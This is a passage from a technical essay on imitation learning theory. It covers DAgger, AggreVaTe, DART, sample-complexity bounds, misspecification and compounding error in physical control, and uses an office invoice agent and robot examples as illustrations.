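The guarantee is useful only if ε_N is small, which means that some policy the learner can represent must agree with the demonstrator almost everywhere, including in the strange situations from early rounds. If clerks decide partly on the basis of phone calls that the agent never hears, relabeling will not remove the disagreement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss that the learner can achieve in the situations it visits. The learner still has some room for error. Leaving aside the constant, uTε_N is smaller than T²ε as long as ε_N is less than T/u times behavior cloning's error ε, or 50 times for u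 = 2 and T = 100.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that interaction isn't always necessary. If the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, enough recordings can reduce its error to zero. The paper finds interaction unavoidable when the learner can't represent the policy exactly and the demonstrator never visits some of the situations the learner reaches. In an intermediate case, the learner reaches no situation more than C times as often as the demonstrator, and the extra cost of behavior cloning is at most the smaller of CuTε and T²ε. If the agent opens the Harlow Ltd account in 1 percent of runs and clerks do so in 0.01 percent, C is at least 100. With u = 2, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, CuTε is at least 20, which is no improvement on the T²ε bound of 10.

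DAgger also depends on the demonstrator giving sound answers in situations they would have avoided. A clerk who opens a half-finished invoice at step 60 has to work out what the agent has already entered, paid and sent before saying what to do next. If the clerk guesses, the agent learns the guess. The theorem doesn't show whether the clerk's answers are sound, because ε and u are both defined relative to whatever the demonstrator does. A clerk who is bad at repairing a record with mistakes in it makes u larger, even if an experienced accountant could fix the record in two steps.

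Robots also pose a physical difficulty. Wang and Kantor write in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) that constantly switching between the policy's actions and the person's makes the system oscillate, and that people find it hard to steer. Many later methods, including human-gated DAgger, let the person decide when to take over and hand back control. This gives better corrections, but Wang and Kantor note that long stretches of human control can take the robot far from the situations it would reach alone.

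Finally, the method requires running a policy that isn't yet good enough. The office agent could practice on a copy of the accounting system, but the copy wouldn't include suppliers who reply to its emails. Ross and colleagues let the demonstrator take some of the actions in early rounds, which makes the runs safer but less informative. If a clerk has a 10 percent chance of acting at each step, the agent completes fewer than one in 30,000 runs of 100 steps on its own. The clerk's share must therefore fall toward zero for the theorem to hold, which leaves the agent making nearly all the decisions.

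### Learning from the cost of mistakes

DAgger gives every disagreement between the learner and the demonstrator the same weight. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the demonstrator keeps the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. A learner that has trouble following the road could therefore reduce its average disagreement by driving off the cliff immediately.

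Their alternative, AggreVaTe (short for Aggregate Values to Imitate), learns from future cost. The learner does the task up to a random step and tries an action, then the demonstrator takes over and finishes. The developer records the total cost from that step on and uses the data from all rounds to train the next policy to choose actions with low future cost. For the office agent, emailing a supplier instead of phoning would add nothing to the cost, a typing slip would add 2, and deleting the backup could add 89. If the model can't get everything right, training would therefore favor protecting the backup over avoiding typing slips.

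After enough rounds, the guarantee is

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + Tε_class

Here ε_class is the average avoidable future cost per decision for the best single policy the learner can represent. The factor u no longer appears because ε_class already includes the full cost of each mistake. Irreversible mistakes can still make the bound large, but the learner is now trained directly to avoid them. As *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, this term can be negative when the comparison is with the demonstrator's own choices, because the learner may find better actions. An agent trained this way could outperform the clerks by acting differently from them, and a standard based on closeness to their behavior would count that against it.

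AggreVaTe requires the developer to supply a measure of cost, and not needing one is among imitation's main attractions. Its data are also harder to collect. AggreVaTe gets only one cost from a 100-step run, while DAgger gets 100 answers, and measuring the cost of a deletion by experiment requires deleting something. Ross and Bagnell allow the demonstrator to estimate the cost instead, and suggest that even a crude estimate could help. They also propose starting with DAgger and using AggreVaTe to refine the result.

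The costs can also mislead the learner, because they are calculated as if a skilled demonstrator will finish the task. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, a short road runs along a narrow ridge and a longer road is safe. The demonstrator drives the ridge easily, so entering it has a low cost. The learner takes the ridge, can't drive it as well, and eventually falls, although it could have managed the safe road.

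### Disturbing the demonstrator instead

*DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories; Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gets examples of recovery without putting the learner in control. It adds random noise to the demonstrator's controls during recording, so the demonstrator has to correct the resulting errors. The developer trains a policy on a first batch of demonstrations, measures how its actions differ from the demonstrator's, and sets the noise for the next batch to resemble those differences in size and direction. An extra scaling factor allows for the larger errors the finished policy might make when it runs alone.

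The supporting theorem concerns the learner's total disagreement over a run, with each step's disagreement scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Between the noisy demonstrator's situations and the learner's own, this total can differ by at most

T × √(D/2)

where D is the KL divergence of the learner's runs relative to the noisy demonstrator's. Gaussian noise keeps D finite, because it gives every possible control some probability. But the bound is loose, since keeping the difference below one step in 100 requires D to be at most 0.0002 for the whole run. The noise also changes the standard of comparison, because a finite divergence from a clerk with a shaky mouse doesn't imply a finite divergence from the clerk.

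In four simulated walking tasks, DART matched DAgger's final performance. On the most complex task, which used a humanoid body, DART's noise reduced the demonstrator's reward during data collection by only 5 percent, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned over 80 percent less than the demonstrator. Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. The robot succeeded 79 percent of the time with DART and 49 percent with behavior cloning. With twice as much noise, DART's success rate fell to 72 percent, possibly because the disturbances were too strong for people to handle. Four teachers are too few to show much about how people in general cope with noise, but DART's advantage over behavior cloning is large.

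For an agent that chooses among separate actions, the corresponding method sometimes replaces the demonstrator's action with a random one, as often as the learner errs. For an office agent that errs once in 1,000 steps, this would produce about 300 disturbances in 3,000 recorded invoices. But few random clicks would reproduce the mistakes the agent tends to make, such as confusing two similar supplier names, and some might delete the backup. Noise works best when errors are small and stay close to the demonstrator's path.

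Wang and Kantor remove the noise from the recording session. They estimate a robot's likely errors from the spread of its predicted actions and from simulated runs, then generate paths that start at disturbed positions and lead back to the recorded one. In their simulations, which used a planning program as the demonstrator, their method performed as well as the best noise level found by trial and error. Like Pomerleau's shifted camera images, the method requires calculating a way back to the recorded path.

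## Theory: when longer tasks cost nothing extra, and when they still do

The bounds so far start from a per-step error ε, but a company chooses how many invoices to record and hopes that training makes ε small enough. In practice, it needs to know how many recorded runs a longer task requires. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length no matter how the learner uses its data, while Foster and colleagues prove that ordinary behavior cloning can avoid any separate penalty for length. Both results are correct, and they differ mainly in whether they assume that the rule an agent learns for one step also applies to the others.

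### A task in which asking doesn't help

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a lower limit of order ST²/N for learners with N recorded runs and S possible situations. The same limit holds for a learner that, like DAgger, performs the task itself for N runs and asks the demonstrator what to do at every step.

Imagine the construction as a filing job. At each step a case arrives and the clerk enters a code for it. The right code earns one point and brings a new case, drawn at random. Any other code locks the account, and the clerk earns nothing for the rest of the run. Nearly all cases are of one common type, and each rare type has a 1/(N + 1) chance of arriving at each step. The right code for a type also changes from step to step without any pattern, so knowing the code for a customs form at step 12 doesn't help at step 13.

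A particular rare type has about a 37 percent chance of never appearing at step 13 in the N runs. If it appears there after deployment, the agent can only guess. With 48 rare types, two possible codes and 3,000 recorded runs, the agent guesses wrong at about 0.3 percent of steps. It loses about 13.5 points on average over 100 steps and about 49 over 200, so doubling the length multiplies the loss by about 3.6.

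Asking the clerk doesn't help, because a learner that enters a wrong code spends the rest of the run in a locked account, where the clerk's answers are worthless. It learns the most by entering the clerk's code every time, which gives it the same data as a recording. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee of uTε, because u equals T when a mistake locks the account. When mistakes can be repaired with little added loss, interaction helps a learner that needs a separate rule for each step. Foster and colleagues credit Rajaraman and co-workers with proving that the loss then grows with uT instead of T².

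### Knowing where actions lead

Rajaraman and colleagues also consider a learner that has only recordings and an exact model of how the environment responds to every action. Their algorithm, MIMIC-MD, splits the recordings in half. It copies the demonstrator in any situation that appears in the first half. For other situations, it uses the second half to estimate how often the demonstrator's runs pass through them and what those runs reach afterward. It then picks actions that would reproduce those frequencies, using the model to calculate where its actions would lead.

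For a deterministic demonstrator, the expected loss is at most of the order of the smaller of

ST^1.5/N and T√(S/N)

Under the first bound, doubling the length multiplies the loss by about 2.8 instead of 4. The second bound grows only in proportion to T but shrinks more slowly as recordings are added. No method can guarantee a loss below the order of ST/N on every task. In the task used to prove this, each run stays in the situation where it began, so a learner that starts in a situation missing from the recordings can lose all T points. Even if it knows how the environment works, it can't infer from that which action the demonstrator would take.

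A good approximate model of the environment is enough for a similar guarantee. A robotics company may have such a simulator. A simulator for the office agent would have to predict how suppliers reply to emails.

In adversarial imitation, the learner practices instead of relying on a model. A second program tries to tell the learner's behavior from the demonstrator's, and the learner adjusts until the second program can't. Suppose that, at an average step, the distribution of the learner's situations and actions is within total variation distance d of the demonstrator's. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total costs over T steps differ by at most Td. The extra factor of T disappears because d already covers the situations the learner reaches. But matching these frequencies usually takes a lot of data. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the error in the estimates typically shrinks only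 with the square root of the number of recordings, and that the method can depart from the demonstrator even where the recordings show the right action. The method also requires letting the learner act before its training is finished.

### Testing whole runs

Behavior cloning can do better than the T² limit without a simulator or practice if its candidate policies are restricted enough. Suppose the company has a list of a million deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the clerks' own. The company discards every candidate that disagrees with a clerk anywhere in the recordings.

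A candidate that would disagree with the clerk at least once in a fraction q of runs survives one recorded run with probability 1 − q, and N runs with probability (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). With 3,000 recorded runs, the chance that any candidate with q above 0.56 percent survives is at most 5 percent. The number of steps doesn't appear in this calculation because longer runs give a bad candidate more opportunities to go wrong, but also give the company equally more opportunities to catch it in the recordings.

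The T²ε argument does not show this because it bounds the chance of a departure by Tε. That bound is accurate when a policy's errors are spread over many runs, but much too high when they cluster in a few. If the agent gets all 100 steps wrong on one invoice in 1,000, ε is 0.001 and Tε is 10 percent, but only 0.1 percent of runs go wrong.

Most learned policies give probabilities, so one disagreement isn't enough to rule them out. Log loss extends the same idea to them. The probability of a whole run is a product of the environment's probabilities for each new situation and the policy's probabilities for each action. The environment's part is the same for every candidate. The policy with the lowest total log loss is therefore the one that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation. Using standard results about it, Foster and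 colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / N

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's whole runs and the demonstrator's. Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from, |Π| is its size, and δ is the allowed chance that the recordings are unrepresentative. The result requires realizability, meaning the demonstrator's policy is in Π.

Their main theorem converts this distance into cost. If the total cost of a run always lies between 0 and R, and the demonstrator is deterministic, then

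J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + 4R × D²

Together, the two results give, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / N

With a million policies, 3,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.047R. For a single bad event, such as deleting the ledger, R is 1, so the agent's chance of causing it is at most 4.7 percentage points above the clerks', whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If the agent can lose one unit at every step, R equals T, and the bound is 4.7 units for 100 steps and 47 for 1,000. This bound grows in proportion to T, while the bound from the older analysis grows with T².

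### Why it doesn't matter who acts

The proof uses the same q, the chance that the clerk and the agent disagree at least once in a run. In the proof of the T²ε bound, the clerk acts and the agent only names the actions it would take. Swapping their roles leaves q unchanged, because the two choose the same actions until they first disagree, and nothing that happens later can undo that disagreement.

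Per-step error doesn't have this symmetry, because an agent that opens the Harlow Ltd account disagrees with the clerk once when the clerk is acting but may disagree 89 times when the agent is acting. Counting the runs that contain a disagreement, instead of the steps where one occurs, lets the proof move from the clerk's situations to the agent's without adding a factor of T.

A run with a disagreement can add at most R to the cost, so the expected extra cost is at most Rq. With probability q, the agent's run contains an action the clerk wouldn't take. A deterministic clerk never produces such a run, so these runs alone contribute at least q to D², which means q is small when D² is small. Foster and colleagues use a weaker inequality, that D² is at least q/4, which gives the 4 in their theorem.

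When each step can carry a penalty of one unit, they also show that no method can improve on growth proportional to T/N for every set of policies. Their proof needs only two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, and the limit holds even if the learner can question the demonstrator and every mistake is easy to repair. So if the demonstrator's policy is in Π, interaction has no general advantage over recordings in how error grows with task length.

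Interactive learning can still help in particular cases. In one of the paper's examples, the demonstrator draws its first action at random from a complicated distribution, and its second action can correct any mistake in the first. A learner with only recordings has to learn that distribution, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the simple correction. In another example, the demonstrator follows one of two policies and never visits the situation that would reveal which. A learner that deliberately goes there identifies the right policy within a few runs, but neither recordings nor ordinary DAgger would lead it there.

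### One rule for all steps, or one for each

The number of recordings required can still grow with T, because |Π| can depend on T. Suppose a job has 50 situations and 10 possible actions. A single rule that applies at every step must choose an action for each situation, so there are 10^50 possible rules. If each of 100 steps needs its own rule, there are 5,000 choices and 10^5000 possible policies. The logarithm of |Π| is then 100 times as large, and the bound requires nearly 100 times as many recordings. To guarantee at most 5 percentage points of extra risk of a single bad event, with δ = 0.05, the company would need about 19,000 recorded runs for the single rule and about 1.8 million for the separate rules. Doubling the task to 200 steps would double the number of runs needed for separate rules but wouldn't change the number needed for the single rule.

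Foster and colleagues use "parameter sharing" to mean using the same rule at every step. The table shows how their bound depends on it, leaving out constants and δ. Π₁ is the set of rules available for a single step.

| Cost of a run | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most R, however long the task | R log\|Π\| / N | TR log\|Π₁\| / N |
| Up to 1 at every step | T log\|Π\| / N | T² log\|Π₁\| / N |

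Rajaraman and colleagues studied the case in the bottom right cell. In the filing job, the codes change unpredictably from step to step, so the learner has to learn the codes for each step separately. If the codes stayed the same, a clerk's answer for a customs form at step 12 would also give the answer for customs forms at step 13 and every later step.

Nearly all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps. A language model, for example, uses the same weights for the thousandth word as for the first. The left-hand column is therefore more relevant to an office agent. But even with shared weights, log|Π| can grow with task length, because a longer task may need a more complicated rule. For instance, the agent may have to remember at step 900 what a supplier promised at step 40. Foster and colleagues found this effect in a test on closing nested brackets, where longer sequences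 needed a more complex policy and the learner's error grew.

The bound also gives no usable number for a large neural network. For a simple class of policies with d adjustable parameters, D² is of the order of d/N, ignoring logarithms. By that formula, a model with a billion parameters would need more than a billion recorded invoices. Large networks often learn from far fewer examples than they have parameters, so the bound doesn't imply that such a model would fail. But the theorem can't be used to certify any particular agent, only to describe how the need for data changes with task length.

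### Every recording must cover the whole job

N counts complete runs, so even with no separate factor of T, the number of recorded steps still grows in proportion to T. If a clerk takes ten seconds per step, demonstrating a run of 10,000 steps takes about 28 hours, and 3,000 such runs take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work.

Shorter excerpts give a weaker guarantee. Suppose the company wants an agent for a 1,000-step job but collects 3,000 excerpts of 100 steps each, taken at random from the job's ten stages. In the example with a million candidates, the calculation limits the average chance of disagreement to 0.56 percent per stage, which adds up to as much as 5.6 percent over the whole job. If the clerks record only the first stage, the other nine go untested. Developers who train agents on many short tasks and deploy them on long ones have a similar problem, because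 the theorem covers only tasks as long as the demonstrations.

### Clerks who vary

For demonstrators who act partly at random, as real clerks do, Foster and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most of the order of

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / N) + R log(N) × log(|Π|/δ) / N

The first term usually dominates when N is large. To make it ten times smaller, the company needs 100 times as many recordings, compared with ten times as many for a deterministic demonstrator.

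σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the cost. It is the sum, over all steps, of the average squared change in expected cost once the demonstrator has chosen an action. A clerk who emails suppliers half the time and phones them the other half adds nothing to σ² if both work equally well, but one who sometimes skips the manager's approval adds a lot if skipping it can lead to a large loss. If none of the demonstrator's random choices affect the expected cost, σ² is zero and the faster rate returns, up to a logarithmic factor.

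σ² is never more than R², so if R is fixed there is still no separate penalty for length. But if every step can cost one unit, σ² can be as large as T², and the number of recordings needed then grows with T² even when all steps share one rule. A matching lower bound shows that this is unavoidable on some tasks, including for learners that can question the demonstrator. The requirement falls to growth in proportion to T if no single choice can change the expected cost by more than a fixed amount in either direction.

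Rajaraman and colleagues had found a faster rate for random demonstrators, with an expected loss of at most about ST² log(N)/N. The two results are compatible because this bound is on the average loss over all the datasets the company might have collected. Suppose clerks phone half the time. They might phone in 48 percent of cases in one dataset and 52 percent in another. If phoning is the worse choice, an agent trained on the first dataset does slightly better than the clerks and one trained on the second does slightly worse, and the differences cancel in the average. But the company trains its agent on only one dataset, and Foster and colleagues show that on some tasks it has a substantial chance of getting a bad one.

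### Clerks who slip

The guarantees above compare the agent with clerks who make mistakes. A company might prefer an agent that works as clerks do when they make no mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this goal by assuming that, at each step, a fraction η of the demonstrator's behavior comes from a source of noise.

With recordings alone, the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, roughly as (1 − η)^(−T), where η is the slip rate per step and T is the number of steps. This factor is one divided by the chance that a recorded run contains no slips. At a slip rate of 1 percent, it is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. In a long task, almost every recording leaves the path a faultless clerk would follow, so the data contain little about the later parts of that path.

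Interaction removes the exponential growth. When the agent acts and the clerk only answers questions, a slip in an answer doesn't push the run off course, so the agent can reach step 900 along a good path and learn what clerks usually do there. If the learner knows the rate and pattern of the noise, Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed grows no faster than T². If the learner doesn't know them, but the faultless clerk is deterministic and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one action, the number of runs doesn't separately depend on T. This is a much larger advantage for interaction than any in the noiseless case, but it applies to an agent meant to be better than its demonstrators and isn't needed for one that only has to stay close to actual human behavior.

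### When no available policy matches the clerks

Realizability is the least plausible assumption for an office agent, because clerks act partly on phone calls that the agent can't hear. Suppose the best policy in Π still disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator on a fraction ε_best of steps. For behavior cloning that minimizes the number of disagreements, Foster and colleagues give a bound that includes a term of RTε_best and is tight in general. When each step can lose one unit of reward, R equals T, so this term is again quadratic in task length, at T²ε_best, and more recordings won't reduce it.

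Log loss also may not select the best policy available. Suppose 0.1 percent of invoices are foreign, and the company can choose between two agents. Agent A copies the clerks perfectly on domestic invoices, but on foreign ones it gives the clerk's action a probability of only 1 percent at every step. Agent B gives the clerk's action a probability of 99.6 percent at every step of every invoice.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
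|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per run, 100 steps | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Runs that depart from the clerk's, 100 steps | 0.1% | 33% |
| Average log loss per run, 1,000 steps | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Runs that depart from the clerk's, 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 98% |

Training on log loss selects agent B at both lengths, no matter how many invoices the company records. It rejects agent A because log loss penalizes that agent heavily at every step of a foreign invoice, even though a run can go wrong only once. If the company could also choose an agent that handled both kinds of invoice perfectly, that agent would have zero log loss and training would select it.

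Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, analyze this failure in general. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(learner) ≤ C × D²(best policy in Π) + an error that shrinks with more data

where each D² is the squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator's whole runs. For log loss, they prove that C must grow at least in proportion to T in some problems. It can be infinite if some policies give zero probability to things the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator's probability for an action is never more than W times the learner's, C is at most of the order of T log W, divided by the allowed chance of failure.

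A different training method, the ρ-estimator, keeps C constant. It compares candidates on whole runs and limits how much any single run can count, so agent A's disasters on foreign invoices wouldn't outweigh its perfect record on the rest. But it has to search for a policy that holds up in comparison with every other policy in Π, which is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, for a simplified class of language models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep C close to constant. Another remedy, which takes less computation, removes the dependence on W by mixing the demonstrator's probabilities into the loss. Those probabilities are available to a developer copying one language model into another, but not when the demonstrator is a clerk.

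They also prove that C grows at least in proportion to T for any method that trains each step with its own loss, if the steps don't share parameters. This covers some interactive methods, including forward training. The result is weaker evidence of practical trouble than it may seem, because the best policy's own error in their example is 2^(−T). At 100 steps, that error is negligible even when multiplied by 100. The result for ordinary log loss is more worrying, since it applies when the best policy's error is large enough to matter.

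Some experimental evidence supports blaming misspecification. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tests imitation in tasks where the learner sees only part of the situation. Behavior cloning's error grew strongly with task length, and DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks when the learner could represent the demonstrator's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* therefore suggests that misspecification may matter more than a shortage of recordings, although other differences between the two sets of experiments could also explain the results.

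Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the growth in C depends on how we measure distance. They use the KL divergence of the demonstrator relative to the learner over whole runs, which log loss minimizes. By that measure, log loss finds a policy almost as close to the demonstrator as the best one in Π, with a factor barely above 1 at any length. The error from limited data now grows in proportion to T, and they argue that under misspecification it does so even when all steps share one rule. They consider this a good tradeoff because more recordings can reduce that error but not C.

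The change of measure is less helpful for someone deciding whether to deploy an agent. With a deterministic clerk, this divergence equals the average log loss per run. At 1,000 steps it is 4.6 for agent A and 4.0 for agent B, so B is closer by this measure. Xu and colleagues show that the extra risk of a bad event is at most the square root of half the divergence, which gives limits of about 1.5 for A and 1.4 for B. Because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, neither limit is informative. A company that ranked the agents by this divergence would deploy B, which departs from the clerks in 98 percent of runs.

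## Theory: exponential error growth in physical control

Every bound so far depends on how often the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's. That measure suits an agent that clicks, since each click is either right or wrong, but it doesn't suit continuous actions such as steering. If a driver turns the wheel by 4.3172 degrees, a good learner might turn it by 4.3169, and it will almost never match the driver's angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when the right action varies gradually with a single input number, a learner given n noiseless examples can get within about 1/n of that action, yet its chance of missing the exact value can remain 100 percent.

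The per-step error ε is then 1, and T²ε exceeds the largest total loss possible in a run. The guarantee for log loss also fails, because the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the demonstrator's is at its maximum. The measures behind the closeness standard fail as well, since the learner's total variation distance from the driver is 1 and its KL divergence is infinite whether it steers a thousandth of a degree off or into a wall. A theory of physical control therefore has to account for the size of each error and how it changes afterward.

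### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Suppose a cart should follow a line, and each step multiplies its distance from the line by a fixed number m. The table shows how far from the line the cart ends up if it makes a single 1 mm error at the start, and if it makes a new 1 mm error in the same direction at every step.

| Steps | One error, m = 0.9 | One error, m = 1.1 | Error at every step, m = 0.9 | Error at every step, m = 1.1 |
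|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 mm | 2.6 mm | 6.5 mm | 16 mm |
| 50 | 0.005 mm | 117 mm | 9.9 mm | 1.2 m |
| 100 | 0.00003 mm | 14 m | 10 mm | 138 m |

At m = 0.9, the cart never strays more than 10 mm, however long the task. At m = 1.1, if the learner is made ten times more precise, the cart takes only about 24 more steps to drift just as far.

The value of m depends on the controller as well as the cart. Suppose the cart drifts back toward the line by itself, with m = 0.9. A controller that responds to a distance x by adding −0.2x lowers m to 0.7, and one that adds +0.2x raises it to 1.1. If the demonstrator never leaves the line, x is always zero in the recordings, so both controllers match them perfectly.

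Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of stability. Start the same machine twice, from different positions and with different controls. The machine is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, after t steps,

distance between the two runs ≤ Cρ^t × (initial distance) + C × the sum, over steps k = 1 to t, of ρ^(t−k) × (difference in controls at step k)

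So the effect of any disturbance fades by a constant factor per step. The cart left alone satisfies this with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. The definition also applies to a machine with a controller that reacts to its position. If the machine is stable under the learner's control, the extra cost is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task is. But without information about how the machine works, a learner can't guarantee that its reactions will keep the machine stable.

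### Two machines that need opposite corrections

The main theorem in Simchowitz and colleagues concerns tasks that look easy. The machine is exponentially stable both alone and under the demonstrator's control, and the demonstrator is deterministic and reacts smoothly. Let e be the training error, meaning the typical size of the difference between the learner's controls and the demonstrator's in the demonstrator's situations, added up over the run. The theorem covers learners with "simple" policies, whose average action depends smoothly on the current situation alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. For some families of tasks, a learner can make e small, but any method that returns a simple policy has, on at least one task in the family, an extra cost of at least the order of

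1.05^T × e

until the cost reaches a fixed ceiling. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If e falls in proportion to the number of recordings, lengthening the task by 14 steps doubles the number required. The result applies to every method that learns from recordings alone, including methods that know the cost function. Nor does it depend on rare disasters, since a companion theorem shows that the large errors occur with a probability that doesn't shrink as the task gets longer.

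The proof builds two machines that produce identical recordings. Each has a sideways position x and a second coordinate y, and the controller can push on both. With one choice of the paper's parameter, they move as follows when nobody controls them:

| | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1.4x + 0.6y | −0.6x + 0.2y |
| Machine B | −0.9x + 0.6y | 0.2y |

Both machines settle at zero. In machine A, a displacement in x pushes y the other way, and y then pulls x back. In machine B, x changes sign and shrinks by a tenth at each step.

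On both machines, the demonstrator adds −0.6y to the sideways motion to cancel the influence of y on x. It also cancels x itself by adding −1.4x on machine A and +0.9x on machine B. But the recordings near zero all start with x = 0, and x stays there, so the term that differs between the machines is always zero. These recordings contain only y shrinking to a fifth of its value at each step, which looks the same on both machines.

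A learner that copies the −0.6y also disables machine A's self-correction, so the learner must correct x itself. Near zero, a smooth policy adds roughly ax, where a is a constant. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + a on machine A and by −0.9 + a on machine B. Copying the wrong demonstrator multiplies the size of x by 2.3 per step. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, so the displacement grows by 15 percent per step on either machine.

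The first displacement comes from imitating another set of recordings, which start far from zero. In these, the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated curve that brings x exactly to zero. The learner's estimate of the curve is slightly off, which leaves a small x that no recording contains. A learner that knew which machine it had could stabilize it. Applying no control would also work, since both machines are stable on their own, but that policy would contradict the recordings.

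These machines were designed to prove a theorem, and the proof doesn't show how many real robots resemble them. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that a smooth copy will stay on course whenever the machine is stable, the demonstrator is steady and the training error is small. In simulations of the construction, the copy's performance in use got worse while its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

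### Policies that hedge

The argument fails if the policy isn't simple. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single coordinate x that each step multiplies by a fixed factor, either 1.1 or −1.1 (the size is arbitrary), whose sign is unknown to the learner. A policy that alternates between adding −1.1x and +1.1x cancels the error within two steps. At worst, a 1 mm error grows to 2.2 mm at the first step and vanishes at the second. A policy with memory could instead infer the sign from the effect of its last action. A deterministic policy without memory can also succeed if it switches abruptly between the two corrections depending on the size of x, but then it isn't smooth.

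Tossing a coin at each step works less well. The error disappears with probability one half and otherwise grows by a factor of 2.2. If the harm can't exceed 1 and the initial error is 0.001, the expected harm at any step stays below about 0.0022, but in a few runs the error grows very large before it disappears. Simchowitz and colleagues study a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, and measure error in a way that gives extra weight to rare large failures. They prove that this error either grows exponentially with T or shrinks more slowly than the training error as recordings accumulate.

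Robotics developers already use policies that aren't simple, such as diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise. They usually do so because people perform the same task in different ways. The theorem suggests that such policies could help even when the demonstrator has only one way of doing the task, though Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence for this preliminary.

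### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking means predicting several actions from one observation and carrying them out without observing again. This helps in the two-machine example, although control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback. The learner's reactions cause the harm there, and while the learner isn't reacting, the machine's own stability shrinks the error.

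In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that if the machine is exponentially stable by itself and the chunks are long enough, the learner's squared distance from the demonstrator's path, totaled over the run, is at most a constant times its squared training error. The constant doesn't depend on T. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the machine and the policy. As a rough illustration, suppose each new look can triple the error, and each blind step multiplies it by 0.9. Eleven blind steps shrink the tripled error to 31 percent of its size, or about 94 percent of the error before the look.

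The theorem requires each candidate policy to be stable when paired with some model of the machine's dynamics, but that model needn't resemble the real machine. The learner must also execute the whole chunk, because if it predicts ten actions and uses only the first, it still reacts at every step. Finally, the real machine must be stable without corrections from the policy. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to whatever position the policy requests. If the machine isn't stable in this way, chunking can make the errors worse.

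A common explanation for chunking is that it leaves fewer decisions in which to go wrong, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that compounding error often motivates long stretches of blind execution. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, dispute this explanation. They assume a machine that may carry errors forward without shrinking them, and a policy whose action changes by at most as much as the situation does. An error can then double at each step, because the machine preserves it and the policy's reaction adds an equal amount, so a training error of e can grow to the order of 2^T × e. With chunks of k steps, all k actions inherit the error from the start of the chunk, so it grows by a factor of at most k + 1 per chunk, and the bound becomes

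(k + 1)^(T/k) × e

For 100 steps, the factor is about 10^30 without chunks, 26 billion with chunks of 10, and 2,601 with chunks of 50. These figures hold only if the learner can predict the last action of a chunk as accurately as the first. The factor still grows with T, unlike the guarantee in Zhang and colleagues, because the machine no longer helps to remove errors.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a policy that chooses a new action at every step, using the observation from k steps earlier. This policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so making fewer decisions can't explain the bound in this setting. Older observations help because less error had built up when the robot made them. The paper's robot experiments also suggest that chunking succeeds partly for reasons unrelated to compounding errors.

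### Demonstrations that stray

The recordings of the two machines were uninformative because x was always zero. Simchowitz and colleagues show that behavior cloning avoids exponential growth if the situations the demonstrator encounters are spread smoothly in every direction, with few near the edge of the region they cover. The result also requires that the demonstrator keep the machine stable and that both the demonstrator's policy and the learned policy be smooth. Once the training error is small enough, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, apart from a term for situations near the edge. This holds for simple policies, and even for machines that are unstable when left alone.

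Spread in the training data helps because it shows the learner how the demonstrator's action changes with the situation. If a smooth policy is accurate throughout a region, it must also react to displacements there roughly as the demonstrator does. Skilled demonstrators tend not to provide this spread, and Pomerleau supplied it artificially by shifting camera images.

### Machines that are unstable when left alone

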